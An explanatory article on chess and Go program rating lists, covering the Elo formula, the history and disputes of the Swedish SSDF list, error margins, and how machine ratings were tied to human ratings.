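# Chess and Go Program Rating Lists as Records of Machine Strength, 1984 to 2026

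## What a machine rating measures

Chess and Go program rating lists use game results to place programs on a numerical scale of strength. The longest-running list dates from 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) began rating the dedicated chess computers then on sale. Volunteers founded two larger lists in 2005, the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT), and both were still adding games in 2026. Go, an East Asian game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones, has a different kind of record. For about ten years before Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, Go programs held ranks on a public server called KGS and played professionals who gave them a head start.

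Chess and Go rating lists are among the longest numerical records of machine ability, so people often consult them when asking whether machines improve smoothly or in jumps. A rating of 3,600 summarises who beat whom, how often and under which conditions, rather than measuring a quantity in the way a height measurement does.

### The Elo formula

Chess players call a chess-playing program an engine, and the chess lists give each engine an Elo rating. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for the US Chess Federation and explained it in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978); the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. An Elo rating is a number whose difference from an opponent's number predicts the average score between the two, where a win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. If d is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

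expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.562, or 64 percent. A gap of 200 gives 1/1.316, or 76 percent, and a gap of 400 gives 1/1.1, or 91 percent.

The formula is easier to grasp as odds. A player's expected score divided by the opponent's is 10^(d/400), so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 200 means about 3.2 to one. Adding rating gaps multiplies the odds. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the formula from this property. If one player scores 90 percent against some generic opponent and another scores 75 percent, their odds are nine to one and three to one, so the first should have odds of three to one against the second, which is a 75 percent score. Taking logarithms turns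 that ratio of odds into a difference, which is the rating gap. The divisor of 400 is a matter of convenience. American players already thought in classes 200 points wide, and with 400 in the formula, a lead of one class gives close to a 75 percent score (the exact gap for 75 percent is 191 points).

Elo himself assumed instead that a player's performances scatter around an average in a normal, bell-shaped curve, with a standard deviation of 200 points. His printed table gives 64, 76 and 92 percent for the three gaps above, so the choice of curve hardly matters until the gaps are large.

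The formula can be inverted to calculate a rating gap from a match result: d = −400 × log10(1/W − 1), where W is the score as a fraction. David, van den Herik and colleagues (2017) used it this way in *Genetic Algorithms for Evolving Computer Chess Programs*. Their experimental engine scored 181.5 points out of 300 against Crafty, a well-known engine that researchers often use as a benchmark. That is 60.5 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 74 rating points.

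An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. A 64 percent score over 100 games could consist of 64 wins and 36 losses, or of 28 wins and 72 draws, and the rating gap would be the same. This matters a lot for strong engines, which draw often. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, the biostatistician Arthur Berg analysed nearly 100,000 CCRL games between engines rated above 2,900 and found that equal opponents drew between 46 and 84 percent of the time, more often as ratings rose. Rating software needs an extra assumption, called a draw model, to handle this. The formula also ignores colour, although White has an advantage from moving first. In the blitz list that CCRL (2026) published in May, White had scored 54.6 percent over almost two million games.

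### Why the level is arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference d between two ratings. An engine rated 2,900 should score 76 percent against one rated 2,700. Adding 500 to both ratings leaves the gap at 200 and the prediction at 76 percent. The same is true of every other pair in the list, so games between its members cannot show which set of numbers is right. The added constant is the list's level. Someone has to choose it, and the basis for that choice, such as a set value for one engine or results against human players, is the list's anchor.

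Doubling every gap in the list, by contrast, would raise the predicted score for the stronger of our two engines from 76 to 91 percent, and a few hundred games would refute that prediction. Games among machines therefore determine the differences between ratings, within a margin of error, but not their overall level.

Elo called the rating scale an "open-ended floating scale" and compared it with scales such as the decibel, which have no reproducible fixed point like the freezing point of water. He set 2000 as the upper limit for a strong club player because American players were used to that number, and he remarked that other numbers would have worked. Ratios between ratings therefore have no meaning, so an engine rated 3600 is not one and a half times as strong as a player rated 2400.

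A rating pool is a set of players connected by games, either directly or through common opponents, and a rating has meaning only inside its pool. CCRL's testers keep several separate lists, and *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) includes two for forms of chess that begin from shuffled starting positions. Stockfish 18, a version of the leading open-source engine, was rated 4,093 in one and 3,829 in the other. Dragon 3.3 was rated 3,998 and 3,734. Both engines were rated 264 points lower in the second list, so Stockfish led Dragon by 95 points in each. Gaps between engines do not always match so well, and the order of closely rated engines can change. For example, Reckless 0.9.0 was 8 points above Stockfish 18 in the first list and 7 below it in the second. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 3,612 in ordinary chess, with each engine running on a single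 processor. This lower rating does not show that CEGT's copy was weaker, because it comes from a different pool.

Ratings from different pools of opponents are not directly comparable, even when they use the same units. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (Acher and Jézéquel, 2026) describes a recent example. Two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, wrote 34 chess engines in 17 programming languages and tested them as they went, mostly against weakened settings of Stockfish. The ratings they arrived at were between 200 and about 1,100 points too high, which the paper attributes to too few games and time limits too short for the engines to search properly. Acher and Jézéquel also warn that ratings of 1800 from an engine list, from FIDE's human ratings and from a private series of games against Stockfish do not indicate the same strength, and that comparing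 two self-made ratings would compare "two different rulers". They therefore made every engine play the same panel of opponents at the same time limit.

The same caution applies to comparing engines with people, because their ratings come from different pools. When Berg was writing, Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, had a FIDE rating of 2,872. In 2023 the engine Lc0 reached 3,610 on the Swedish list. The formula converts that difference into an expected score of nearly 99 percent for Lc0. That may well be about right, but the subtraction is valid only if the levels of the two pools match, and evidence of that has to come from games between people and machines.

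Even when two rating lists have matching levels, a 200-point gap may not correspond to the same score in both. Berg tested the formula on about 2.1 million games between human players rated 2,000 or more, and separately on the CCRL engine games. Weaker players did somewhat better than the formula predicts among humans, while favourites did better than predicted among engines. Both effects were small, around two percentage points for each standard deviation of rating gap, but they mean that the rating distance between strong and weak players can differ from pool to pool, as the level can.

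### What one chess entry covers

A program's rating belongs to a particular version of it, together with the computer it ran on, the time it had to think, and usually its opening book, a stored set of first moves that it plays without thinking. The Swedish list shows this most plainly, since one program may appear in it several times. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Arasan 23.4 is rated 3,524 on an eight-core AMD Ryzen 1800X and 3,439 with the same book on the much older Intel Q6600. The 85-point difference corresponds to an expected score of 62 percent for the faster machine. The commentary treats another newcomer, Rebel 16.2, as a "combo" of the program and the book that Jeroen Noomen wrote for it. On CCRL's lists, all engines begin from general books of up to 12 moves, so the book is a shared test condition that is not designed to favor any engine.

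A rating also reflects how much thinking time the program had. Time controls are usually written as moves over minutes, so 40/15 means 40 moves in 15 minutes. SSDF has long used slow tournament games that allow two hours for the first 40 moves. Banks describes a CCRL blitz game as two minutes per side plus one second per move. The testers scale these times to a reference processor so that a faster computer does not give an engine more computation.

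David and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on whether the time control changes the rating gaps between engines. With five minutes per side, their engine trailed Junior, a former world computer champion, by 38 points over 300 games. With an hour per side, it trailed by 63 points over 100 games, and its lead over another commercial engine, Fritz, shrank from 28 points to 10. Chance, hardware or the clock could each explain these changes, because the hour-long games were few and ran on a different processor. Acher and Jézéquel give a rough formula for the standard error of a match result, 400 / (ln 10 × √(N × s × (1 − s))) for a score s over N games, which yields about 35 points for 100 games. The error margin, the 95 percent range printed beside each rating in the lists, would then be about 70 points either way, or somewhat less after allowing for draws. CCRL gets smaller margins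 by playing many more games. In the first of the two lists above, Stockfish 18 has a margin of plus or minus 9 points after 5,897 games.

Unlike a human player, a given engine version does not age. Testers can set it up again years later, on the old machine or a new one, and it will play about as well as it ever did.

### Kyu, dan and handicap stones

Go players traditionally measure the difference in strength between two players in stones. The weaker player takes Black and places extra stones on the empty board before White's first move, and the difference is the number of stones that makes the game even. Each rank is a difference of one stone. According to KGS's *Rating System*, ranks on KGS start at 30 kyu for beginners and count down to 1 kyu, then continue from 1 dan up to 9 dan for the strongest amateurs. A 2 dan is therefore four ranks above a 3 kyu and should give that player four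 stones.

The Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* gives nine stones as the usual limit, so there is no standard handicap for a wider gap. One stone per rank is also not quite exact. The Go server Pandanet found that it slightly favours White and divided each rank into two steps to get closer. The bias arises because Black moves first in an even game and White receives a few points in compensation. A "one-stone" handicap only removes those points, which are worth about half a stone.

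Go's unit of strength is quite unlike that of chess. Pratesi's *The Go Ranking System of Arpad Elo* points out that ranks based on handicap stones cannot carry over to other games, whereas the Elo system works for any game with winners and losers. European Go ratings link the two by convention, allotting 100 points to each rank, with an average 6 kyu at 1500 and an average 5 kyu at 1600. As in chess, however, the level is not fixed. KGS's ranks run from 30 kyu to 9 dan, and the amateur ranks of the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese professional organisation, run from 25 kyu to 8 dan.

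Professional dan ranks are also numbered from 1 to 9, but they belong to a separate scale that is easily confused with the amateur one. The Nihon Ki-in's *Dan and Kyu ranks* describes professional ranks as "incomparably stronger than amateur ranks". A professional organisation awards them as titles. KGS calculates amateur ranks from recent results, but it only displays professional ranks, marking them with a "p". Adjacent professional ranks also differ by much less than one handicap stone. A program that reached 5 dan on KGS was therefore as strong as a good amateur and still well below a professional 1 dan.

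### The records

The founding dates of the chess lists below come from the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* page. The dates for Go are approximate.

| Record | Dates | What it rates | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF list | from 1984 | Chess programs on named hardware | Slow games between machines; 162,991 by May 2023 |
| CCRL | from 2005 | Chess engines, in several separate lists | Games between engines; 1,961,809 in the blitz list by May 2026 |
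| CEGT | from 2005 | Chess engines, in several separate lists | Games between engines; 2,097,935 in the 40/20 list by February 2026 |
| KGS ranks | about the ten years before 2016 | Go programs, by account | Games on the server, mostly against people, with and without handicap |
| Handicap games | mainly the same years | Go programs | Individual games against professionals, with the number of stones |

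Programs on KGS played in the same pool as thousands of human players, so their ranks could be compared directly with human ranks. The chess lists had to establish that comparison separately. The handicap games were also played against humans, and against the best of them, but there are few such games. Elo noted that his formula gives no definite rating for a score of 100 percent or zero, and a single game that one side wins always produces one of those scores. The only numerical measure of strength from one such game is therefore the number of handicap stones on the board at the start.

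## How the Swedish chess computer list was made

In 1979 Johan Enroth started the SSDF, a Swedish group for owners of chess computers, around a magazine called PLY, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page. The magazine printed the results of games between machines, but readers could not easily tell from them how much stronger one machine was than another. In 1984 Göran Grottling, a journalist in Gothenburg, had the idea of converting the results into ratings with Elo's table. He told Mally (1990), in *Interview mit dem Interviewer*, that the work took many evenings with pencil, paper and a pocket calculator. A machine called the Prestige had the highest rating, and PLY printed the list in its next issue. Lars Hjorth, a member who had programmed a chess computer, soon wrote software to do the calculation. Thoralf Karlsson took over the list in 1990, and Lars Sandin succeeded him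 as chairman of the SSDF in 2013.

### Testing at home

The fullest account of the procedure is a set of questions and answers that Grottling posted online in July 1995 for the SSDF. SSDF members tested programs at home on their own computers, and most vendors would lend a machine or two when a new model came out. The SSDF accepted results only from members with no commercial interest in computer chess. Every few weeks the list's manager telephoned the testers, collected their results and suggested which programs to pair next.

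All games in the main list allowed 40 moves in two hours, the time control used for ordinary human ratings. A normal match had 20 games with alternating colours. Each program needed its own computer so that it could also calculate during its opponent's turn. Testers followed the manual or the programmer's advice on settings and used the "tournament" opening book if there was a choice. They did not accept early draws like those grandmasters agree to, and they continued games for longer than human players would. Gunnar Blomstrand, one of the most productive testers, usually continued until one program's own evaluation showed it the equivalent of ten pawns behind.

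Before automation, a person had to relay every move between the two machines by hand. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played well over 40,000 games in eleven years, and one of them had played 5,770. Grottling told Mally in 1990 that about ten people produced some 90 percent of the results. The keenest testers were single people and pensioners, and some ran two or three games at once. In November 1994 the SSDF began using a system by Christian Donninger of Vienna that let two PCs play each other unattended. The number of games played by PC programs rose sharply, but dedicated chess computers still needed a person to move the pieces.

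The list depended on honest testers. They kept written records, and several people usually tested the same program, so a false series of results would stand out. This check failed at least once, when one tester owned the only machine of its type in Sweden and its rating rose with each batch of results he sent in. Grottling could not tell whether the results were true, because chance alone can produce long runs of good scores. The SSDF eventually stopped using him as a tester, and the machine no longer appeared in the list. In 1990 Grottling still did not know whether he had treated the man unfairly.

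### From match scores to ratings

For each entry, Hjorth's program applied Elo's formulas to the average rating of the opponents and the share of points scored. For example, Sandin's *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* includes Lc0 0.29.0, a chess engine built around a neural network, which had scored 63 percent against opponents with an average rating of 3,493. That score corresponds to a lead of 92 points, which gives 3,585, and the printed rating is 3,586. The SSDF set the level of the whole list separately, using games against human players.

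The SSDF regarded matches between opponents more than 400 points apart as meaningless. At that distance, one game has a large effect on the estimated rating gap. By the rating formula, a program 400 points stronger should score about 18 out of 20. A score of 18 implies a lead of 382 points and a score of 19 a lead of 512, a difference of 130. Between equal programs, scoring 11 instead of 10 changes the estimate by only 35 points.

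Within that limit, the SSDF wanted each new program to play many kinds of opponents, including old ones. It also kept counting old results after the machines were no longer sold. The first list of 1995 was based on 41,088 games by 136 computers, but it showed only 59 of them. The SSDF had removed 68 others to save space, and nine more had not yet played the 100 games required for a place. It kept their games because they made the list more stable. They also linked new PC programs to the dedicated machines of 1984 through a chain of opponents.

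Limited equipment also affected which processor the SSDF used to test each program. In 1993 and 1994, about half of the testers with PCs had a fast version of the Intel 486 processor and half had a slow one. The SSDF gave the fast machines to the programs it expected to be strongest and tested Hiarcs 2, the winner of the 1993 world championship in Munich, on the slow ones. When readers complained, the SSDF replied that the results had vindicated its choice, because Hiarcs 2 had reached a rating of 2208 after 229 games and, by its estimate, would have reached 2250 at most on the faster processor.

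### Books aimed at one opponent

Besides saving thinking time, an opening book can exploit the weaknesses of a particular rival. Its author studies how the rival plays, finds a line in which it goes wrong, and stores the winning replies, so the program can win without having to find the moves itself. Computer chess enthusiasts called these killer books or killer libraries. They were especially effective on the Swedish list because the SSDF counted repeated games. The SSDF argued that repetition hardly mattered statistically, since a program was as likely to repeat a win as a loss. That holds only if repetition is accidental, and a killer book's author picks the games to be repeated.

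Ed Schröder, the Dutch programmer of Rebel, tried to measure the effect. *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (Schröder, 1996) reports matches he ran between MChess Pro 5 and three leading competitors on identical Pentium PCs, with the SSDF's time control and with repeated games included. MChess beat Genius 3 by 7.5 to 2.5, Schröder's own Rebel 6 by 13 to 1 and Hiarcs 3 by 19 to 0. At the time, the three losing programs ranked first, third and ninth on the Swedish list. A score of 13 to 1 would normally mean a rating lead of about 446 points.

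Schröder also explained the method, which MChess's book editor, Sandro Necchi, had described to Rebel's book editor. Necchi chose an opening, watched how a rival program handled it, and added the refutation to the book as soon as the rival made a mistake. In one game Genius castled on move 11, which lost by force. MChess followed its book to move 19 and found a forced checkmate on its first move without it. For each game Schröder noted the move at which MChess left its book and how it then assessed its position. The 19 games against Hiarcs contain only nine combinations of move and assessment, and one of them, an advantage of more than seven pawns at move 35, occurs six times.

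Marty Hirsch, who developed MChess, had written a few weeks earlier that opening preparation mattered less than people thought, because an SSDF rating rested on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder put the benefit at 100 points or more. Suppose that a program would normally score 50 percent against each of twenty opponents, and that its book raises this to 90 percent against three of them. Its overall score becomes 56 percent, which is worth 42 points. To gain 100 points, it would need the same result against seven of the twenty. Having many opponents therefore limits the gain from a book that works against only a few top rivals, but limits it much less when the same trap works against many programs, as Schröder said this one did.

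The SSDF's own matches showed big swings too. *Fritz 4 and the SSDF* (Berger, 1996) lists three results: MChess 4 lost to Hiarcs 3 by 6.5 to 13.5, MChess 5 then beat Hiarcs 3 by 16.5 to 3.5, and MChess 5 lost to Hiarcs 4 by 6.5 to 13.5. Berger attributed these swings to a series of killer books. Improvements to the engines probably explain some of the change, but ordinary progress would hardly take MChess 5 from 82 percent against Hiarcs 3 to 32 percent against Hiarcs 4.

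The SSDF had already answered the general complaint in 1995. It disliked killer books but saw little it could do, since someone would surely protest if it disqualified the games. Its remedy was to use a variety of opponents, above all old programs that a book's author had probably never owned. Grottling had similarly told Mally that nobody had time to tune a book against 40 rival machines.

Automatic play weakened that argument, because a computer could now do the tuning overnight. Dirk Frickenschmidt, a computer chess enthusiast, described the method in an exchange that Hyatt (1998) quoted in *Re: Fritz 5 and SSDF and auto232 drivers*. Before releasing a program, its maker plays a long series of games against an opponent already on the list, discards the losses and puts the wins into the opening book. During the SSDF's test, a feature that favours successful openings then leads the program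 to the stored wins. Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, replied that there was no need to forbid this. A program that learned from its defeats would not lose the same way twice, and a programmer who did not add learning would have to accept a lower rank. Chris Whittington, another programmer, had given Schröder much the same advice in 1996 and called the contest an arms race.

One participant in the 1996 discussion suggested starting games from random positions taken from grandmaster play, with each program playing both sides. CCRL's general opening books later served a similar purpose, but the SSDF kept giving each program its own book. In its December 2023 list, Stockfish 16 used a book called "Aggressive 5.6" and Dragon 3.3 used one by another author.

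### Vendors and the Fritz 5 dispute

The SSDF relied on vendors for copies of programs as well as for machines. It estimated that it needed about ten original sets of disks to supply 15 to 20 testers, which was more than a small association could afford. Most programmers sent copies as soon as they could because they wanted to know where their program would stand. ChessBase, the Hamburg company that published Fritz, was slower, and the SSDF gave this as its reason for starting to test Fritz 3 late. The TASC R30, a chess computer, was still missing from the list in 1995 because neither its maker nor any retailer would lend one.

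Fritz 4 entered the list in 1996 in 28th place with 2285 points, more than 80 below Fritz 3. Berger blamed the test conditions. Fritz 4 needed a lot of memory, and he doubted that every tester had enough. It had also played only dedicated chess computers, apart from Genius 4. This may be why ChessBase insisted on particular conditions for the next version.

Fritz 5 reached the top of the list in February 1998, and the following month Ossi Weiner, whose Munich company sold the rival program ChessGenius, published a long attack titled *The Fritz 5 scandal* (Weiner, 1998). He wrote that ChessBase had supplied the SSDF with a version of Fritz that nobody could buy. It would not run with less than 64 megabytes of memory, while other programs played with 32, and it also required the Powerbook, a large opening book that ChessBase sold separately. ChessBase had also supplied its own software for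 automatic play, which it would not release. Rivals therefore could not prepare against Fritz as ChessBase could against them, and nobody outside the company could check what the software did during a game.

Weiner claimed that Fritz 5 scored 80 to 100 points better in automatic games than in games played by hand. He based this mainly on 134 manual games from the British magazine *Selective Search*, which put Fritz fourth, and on about 50 games by another tester. Ignoring draws, the error margin is about 59 points either way for 134 games and about 96 for 50. The manual games also came from different testers with different opponents. These games were a good reason to investigate, but they could not show that the software had manipulated anything.

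The extra memory was probably the least important of the charges. The SSDF had cited the programmer Kathe Spracklen's estimate that doubling the memory a program uses to store positions it has already examined gains about 7 points, and it had found nothing to contradict this. The SSDF's 1995 rules promised each program its best settings and its tournament book, and ChessBase could argue that the Powerbook was that book. For Weiner, the basic principle was that the SSDF tested only what the public could buy. The secret software was harder to defend under either rule, since an outsider could not repeat the test.

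Weiner's own side had set a precedent in 1995, when the SSDF tested a special version of ChessGenius 4 for the older DOS operating system because the version on sale ran under Windows and could not yet play automatically. Weiner replied that the SSDF had asked for it, that the engine and the book were identical, and that the two versions differed in speed by less than 2 percent. He did not accuse the SSDF of bad faith, but he called its acceptance of ChessBase's requests a serious mistake. He also offered 3,000 German marks to the first person to write software that would let all the leading programs play each other automatically. The German press covered the quarrel, and Liebert's *Eine Frage der Ehre* (1998) presented it as an attack on ChessBase, the SSDF, the magazine that published the article and the grandmaster John Nunn.

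Fritz 5 kept its place and led the list at the end of 1998. Some vendors had talked of withholding their programs, and at least one, Schröder, did. Laight (1999) wrote in *Re: Chess Tiger - Is It Really 2696 ELO?* that by December 1999 Schröder had asked the SSDF not to rate his programs. Rebel returned to the list in 2023 as joint work by Schröder and Whittington.

### What the printed margins mean

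The SSDF printed an error margin beside every rating and repeatedly asked readers to take it seriously. In its 1995 answers, it explained that in a list of 60 computers about three ratings would lie outside their margins, and nobody could know which. It also warned that two equal programs "may well" finish one 40-game match 28 to 12 and the next 12 to 28. That is an exaggeration, since without draws a given program scores at least 28 points against an equal opponent only about once in 120 matches. But 40 games still leave a margin of about 108 rating points either way.

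The margins of error in the December 2023 list can be calculated from a program's score and number of games. Stockfish 16 had played five matches of 40 games and scored 115 points out of 200, or 57.5 percent. Acher and Jézéquel's formula, which treats every game as a win or a loss, gives a standard error of about 25 rating points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 49 points either way, and the list gives +50 and −48. For Lc0 0.29.0, which scored 63 percent in 600 games, the same calculation gives a margin of 29 points, and the list gives +30 and −28.

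The SSDF's margins therefore look like those of a model without draws. But strong engines draw often, and draws make results scatter less because they lie closer to the average than wins or losses do. If d is the share of draws and s the score, the variance of one game falls from s(1 − s) to s(1 − s) − d/4. If 160 of Stockfish 16's 200 games were draws, for example, it would have reached its 115 points with 35 wins and 5 losses. The variance would drop from 0.244 to 0.044, and the margin, which shrinks with the square root of the variance, from 49 rating points to about 21. Lc0 scored 63 percent, so it can have drawn at most 74 percent of its games. If it drew 70 percent, its margin would be about 14 rating points instead of 29. These draw rates are assumptions, as the list gives match scores without the number of draws, but they seem plausible for engines of this strength, given Berg's figures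 for CCRL.

So the list's printed margins at the top were probably wider than chance alone required. But repeated games make the true margin wider. If 200 games consist of 50 different ones, each played four times, they carry no more information than 50 games, and the margin doubles. The calculation also leaves out prepared books and differences between testers' machines. Berger had argued in 1996 that such things could push a rating off by more than the printed margin. Lc0's lead over Stockfish 16 was four points, which is too small to be meaningful under any of these assumptions.

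### The last list

By then few people were keeping the list going. Tony Hedlund, who had looked after its database of games since 1997, died in November 2019, and Sandin, in *In memory of Tony Hedlund*, called him a key part of the association's strength over the previous ten years. The blog post *SSDF* (2012) had praised the slow games for coming closest to the conditions of human play, but complained that the SSDF tested few new programs and took a long time to collect enough games. Testing was still slow in 2023. The list had 161,668 games at the end of 2022, according to Sandin's *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31*, and 164,540 a year later, an increase of 2,872, or about 240 a month. In 1990, when people still moved the pieces by hand, the testers played 300 to 400 games a month.

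The list of 31 December 2023, which Sandin posted four days into the new year, covered 440 computers. Lc0 0.29.0 was first with 3586, ahead of Stockfish 16 with 3582 and Stockfish 15 with 3573. No later list is known, but the SSDF does not appear to have announced an end. In his post, Sandin introduced five new entries, wrote that some of them needed more games, and did not mention ending the list. An online encyclopedia article states that the association discontinued the list on 31 December 2023.

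The same article has a table of the program in first place at the end of each year, which is convenient for plotting four decades of progress. Its last row gives the right rating, 3586, but credits it to Lc0 0.26.3, an older version that was rated 3569. The row for 2022 also names Lc0 0.26.3, with a rating of 3581, but Sandin's list for that date has Lc0 0.28.2 in first place with 3575.

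## Tying the Swedish list to human ratings, and how it drifted

Games between machines cannot set the overall level of the SSDF list, so the association used tournament games against people. The results led it to lower the whole list seven times between 1985 and 2000. It last changed the level in August 2000, so Lc0's 3586 points at the end of 2023 still depend on that decision.

### From 1985 to 1991

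Suppose a few machines play people with known ratings, and the results imply an average rating of 1800 for the machines. If the list gives the same machines an average of 1850, every entry on it should lose 50 points. This includes machines that never played a person, because the games between machines link all their ratings.

The SSDF lowered the level of its list by 49 points in 1985 and then by another 23, according to a table on the Chessprogramming wiki that draws on the association's own history. It took off 17 to 22 points in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. The six reductions total 180 to 185 points, so two machines listed at 1800, one in early 1985 and the other in 1990, could differ in strength by that much.

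Thoralf Karlsson, the SSDF's chairman, later said that one reason for the early changes was that the association had at some points discarded its older games against people. It believed that players had become better at exploiting the weaknesses of chess programs, so keeping the older results would have made the programs look too strong.

From the summer of 1991 the list's level stayed fixed, based on 337 tournament games that machines had played against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. If the machines scored about half the points, that many games determine their average strength to within about 37 points either way, ignoring draws. The list's level has that accuracy only for machines like those that had played, and only on the Swedish rating scale.

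The SSDF estimated in 1995 that American ratings were about 150 points above Swedish ones, with a larger difference below 2000. The *rec.games.chess.computer FAQ* (Pribut, 1995) told American readers to add 180 points to Swedish ratings, but it also equated the program Genius's Swedish rating of 2431 with an American rating of 2650, a difference of 219 points.

In 1995 the SSDF was confident that a machine playing enough games against Swedes would end up close to its listed rating. It noted that its ratings agreed fairly well with the results of the Aegon tournament, a yearly event in the Netherlands in which people played computers. But it admitted that meaningful games against people were becoming harder to arrange as the programs improved, and it never added to the original 337.

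In January 2000, Stephen Boak, a contributor to an online computer chess forum, criticized this in *Less Mud, More Light* (Boak, 2000). He pointed out that the original opponents had Swedish rather than FIDE ratings, that the games were long past, and that most of the players were well below master strength. The latest programs were rated far outside the range of those opponents, so nobody had measured the top of the list against people. Graham Laight, who debated him, thought that a chess player was a chess player, whether human or machine. Boak answered with the example of two runners, one very good over long distances but poor at sprinting, the other moderate at both. Which runner ranks higher depends on the race, although neither has changed and neither ranking is wrong.

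The strongest machines in the games that anchored the list to human ratings were Mephisto and Fidelity computers with a Motorola 68020 processor, rated roughly 2100 in the mid-1990s. The list had its first rating above 2600 in 1999, and the 500 points in between came only from games among machines.

### The cut of August 2000

In August 2000 the SSDF took 100 points off every rating. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) reprinted Karlsson's explanation that the best programs on the latest hardware were clearly doing worse against people than the list seemed to predict. He suggested three possible causes: the difference between Swedish and international ratings, a "human learning effect", and "some kind of 'spreading effect'" in a list built on games between computers. He did not know whether one of them or a combination was responsible.

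The SSDF calculated the size of the correction from recent tournament games between computers and rated players, compiled by an enthusiast named Chris Carson. According to Sonas, an American chess statistician, the calculation used about 100 games from 1997 to 2000. The human players had an average FIDE rating below 2400, and only two of the events included really strong grandmasters. Karlsson also had to estimate how the computers in those events compared with the SSDF's own, since many were different machines.

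A larger sample from the same collection gives some idea of how good the correction was. Koroljow (2000), in *More Inferences from Chris Carson's Data*, analysed 168 games by 30 combinations of program and hardware. He posted this in September, a month after the cut, so the SSDF cannot have relied on it, although he had published a simpler analysis in July. The programs won 78 games, drew 60 and lost 30, scoring 64.3 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2419.

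Putting these two figures into Elo's formula gives a lead of 102 points and a rating of about 2522. Koroljow got 2542 because he applied the formula to each game separately. The opponents' ratings ranged from 2035 to 2795, and a program gains little from meeting very weak players, since it would already score nearly full points against them. It therefore needs a higher rating to score 64.3 percent against this field than against 168 players all rated 2419.

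He then simulated the 168 games a million times for each of many assumed ratings and rejected the ratings that made the real score too unlikely. This left a range of 2504 to 2579, which Koroljow called a 95 percent interval. His method cuts off 5 percent at each end, so the range covers 90 percent. The usual 95 percent interval would run from about 2498 to 2586. Allowing the programs to differ from one another by up to 400 points moved only the upper end of his range, to 2595.

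The corrected list fits this reasonably well. Among programs of the kind in Carson's collection, *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) lists Rebel 8 at 2413 on a 200 MHz Pentium and Fritz 6 at 2614 on a 450 MHz processor. The midpoint of that range is 2514, but without the cut it would be 2614, higher than Koroljow's games allow.

Two biases remain, and they work in opposite directions. Some programs in Carson's games ran on faster machines than the SSDF's, including one with eight processors. The list would have predicted even better results on that hardware, so a cut of 100 points may have been too small. The other bias comes from the opponents' strength. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, August 2003) reported that top programs did worse than the formula predicts when they were rated more than 100 points above a human opponent, and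 better than it predicts against players above 2600. If so, games against people averaging below 2400 would make the programs look weaker than they were against grandmasters, and the cut may have been too large for predicting grandmaster games.

### Gains against grandmasters

In the summer of 2003, Karlsson reported on ChessBase that Shredder 7.04 had reached 2810 on the list after 465 games, the first rating above 2800 since the cut. Only two people, Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, had ever had a FIDE rating above 2800. In October, shortly before Kasparov played a match against a version of Fritz, Sonas (2003) argued in *Man vs Machine* that the resemblance between the list's ratings and FIDE ratings was misleading.

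Sonas looked for every event, excluding blitz games, in which a program on the best available hardware faced a player rated 2700 or more. The last seven, played over about five years, all ended in draws while the leading Swedish rating kept rising. By his estimate, the top grandmasters had been about 300 points stronger than the best machines a decade earlier. The machines had since caught up, but Sonas saw no sign that they were pulling ahead and doubted that they necessarily would.

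His main numerical evidence came in the November article. He calculated performance ratings, meaning the rating that would explain a set of results, for top computers against people in three periods:

| Period | Performance rating against people |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 1997 | 2444 |
| 1998 to 2000 | 2647 |
| 2001 to 2003 | 2709 |

The Swedish list was rising by about 70 points a year, of which Sonas attributed 40 to faster hardware and 30 to better software. Between the first two periods in the table, the computers gained 203 points against people, or about 68 a year, which matched the list. In the next three years they gained only 62 in total, and even that came from better results against weaker players, since people rated above 2550 were doing as well as they had five years earlier. Sonas concluded that the SSDF had reset its level when computers were doing unusually well and that its ratings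 had started drifting upward again.

He also offered a reason why progress against machines might not carry over to games against people. A program that searches 17 moves ahead finds everything that a program searching 15 or 16 ahead finds, and more. The extra depth matters less against a grandmaster, who does not calculate nearly that far. The same goes for opening books, because a new program can come with lines prepared against older programs on sale but not against people.

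Christian Donninger, whose software had automated the Swedish matches, was by then developing a chess machine called Brutus. In the August article Sonas had ranked it second among computers after it scored 9 out of 11 at a grandmaster tournament in Lippstadt. Donninger (2003), in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, objected to his own machine's high ranking. Eleven games are weak evidence, with a 95 percent margin of more than 160 points either way even if draws reduced the scatter. He also doubted that a rating earned against people applies against machines, since some specialists did far better against computers than their ratings would suggest. The weak results against low-rated players did not surprise him, because Elo's model was known to overestimate the favourite when the rating gap is large, particularly among grandmasters, who can often draw a worse position.

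Kasparov drew two matches against machines in 2003, as Coding Horror's *Chess* recounts, but the drawn matches soon ended. In October 2004, three grandmasters played three machines in Bilbao. ChessBase (2004) reported that the grandmasters lost the first round by 0.5 to 2.5 but came close to winning every game in the second. The machines won the event by 8.5 to 3.5, and IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) treated it as the turning point. In June 2005 Hydra, Donninger's successor to Brutus, beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5.5 to 0.5. At the end of 2006 Kramnik, then world champion, lost to Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 without winning a game. In one of his two losses, he overlooked a checkmate on the next move.

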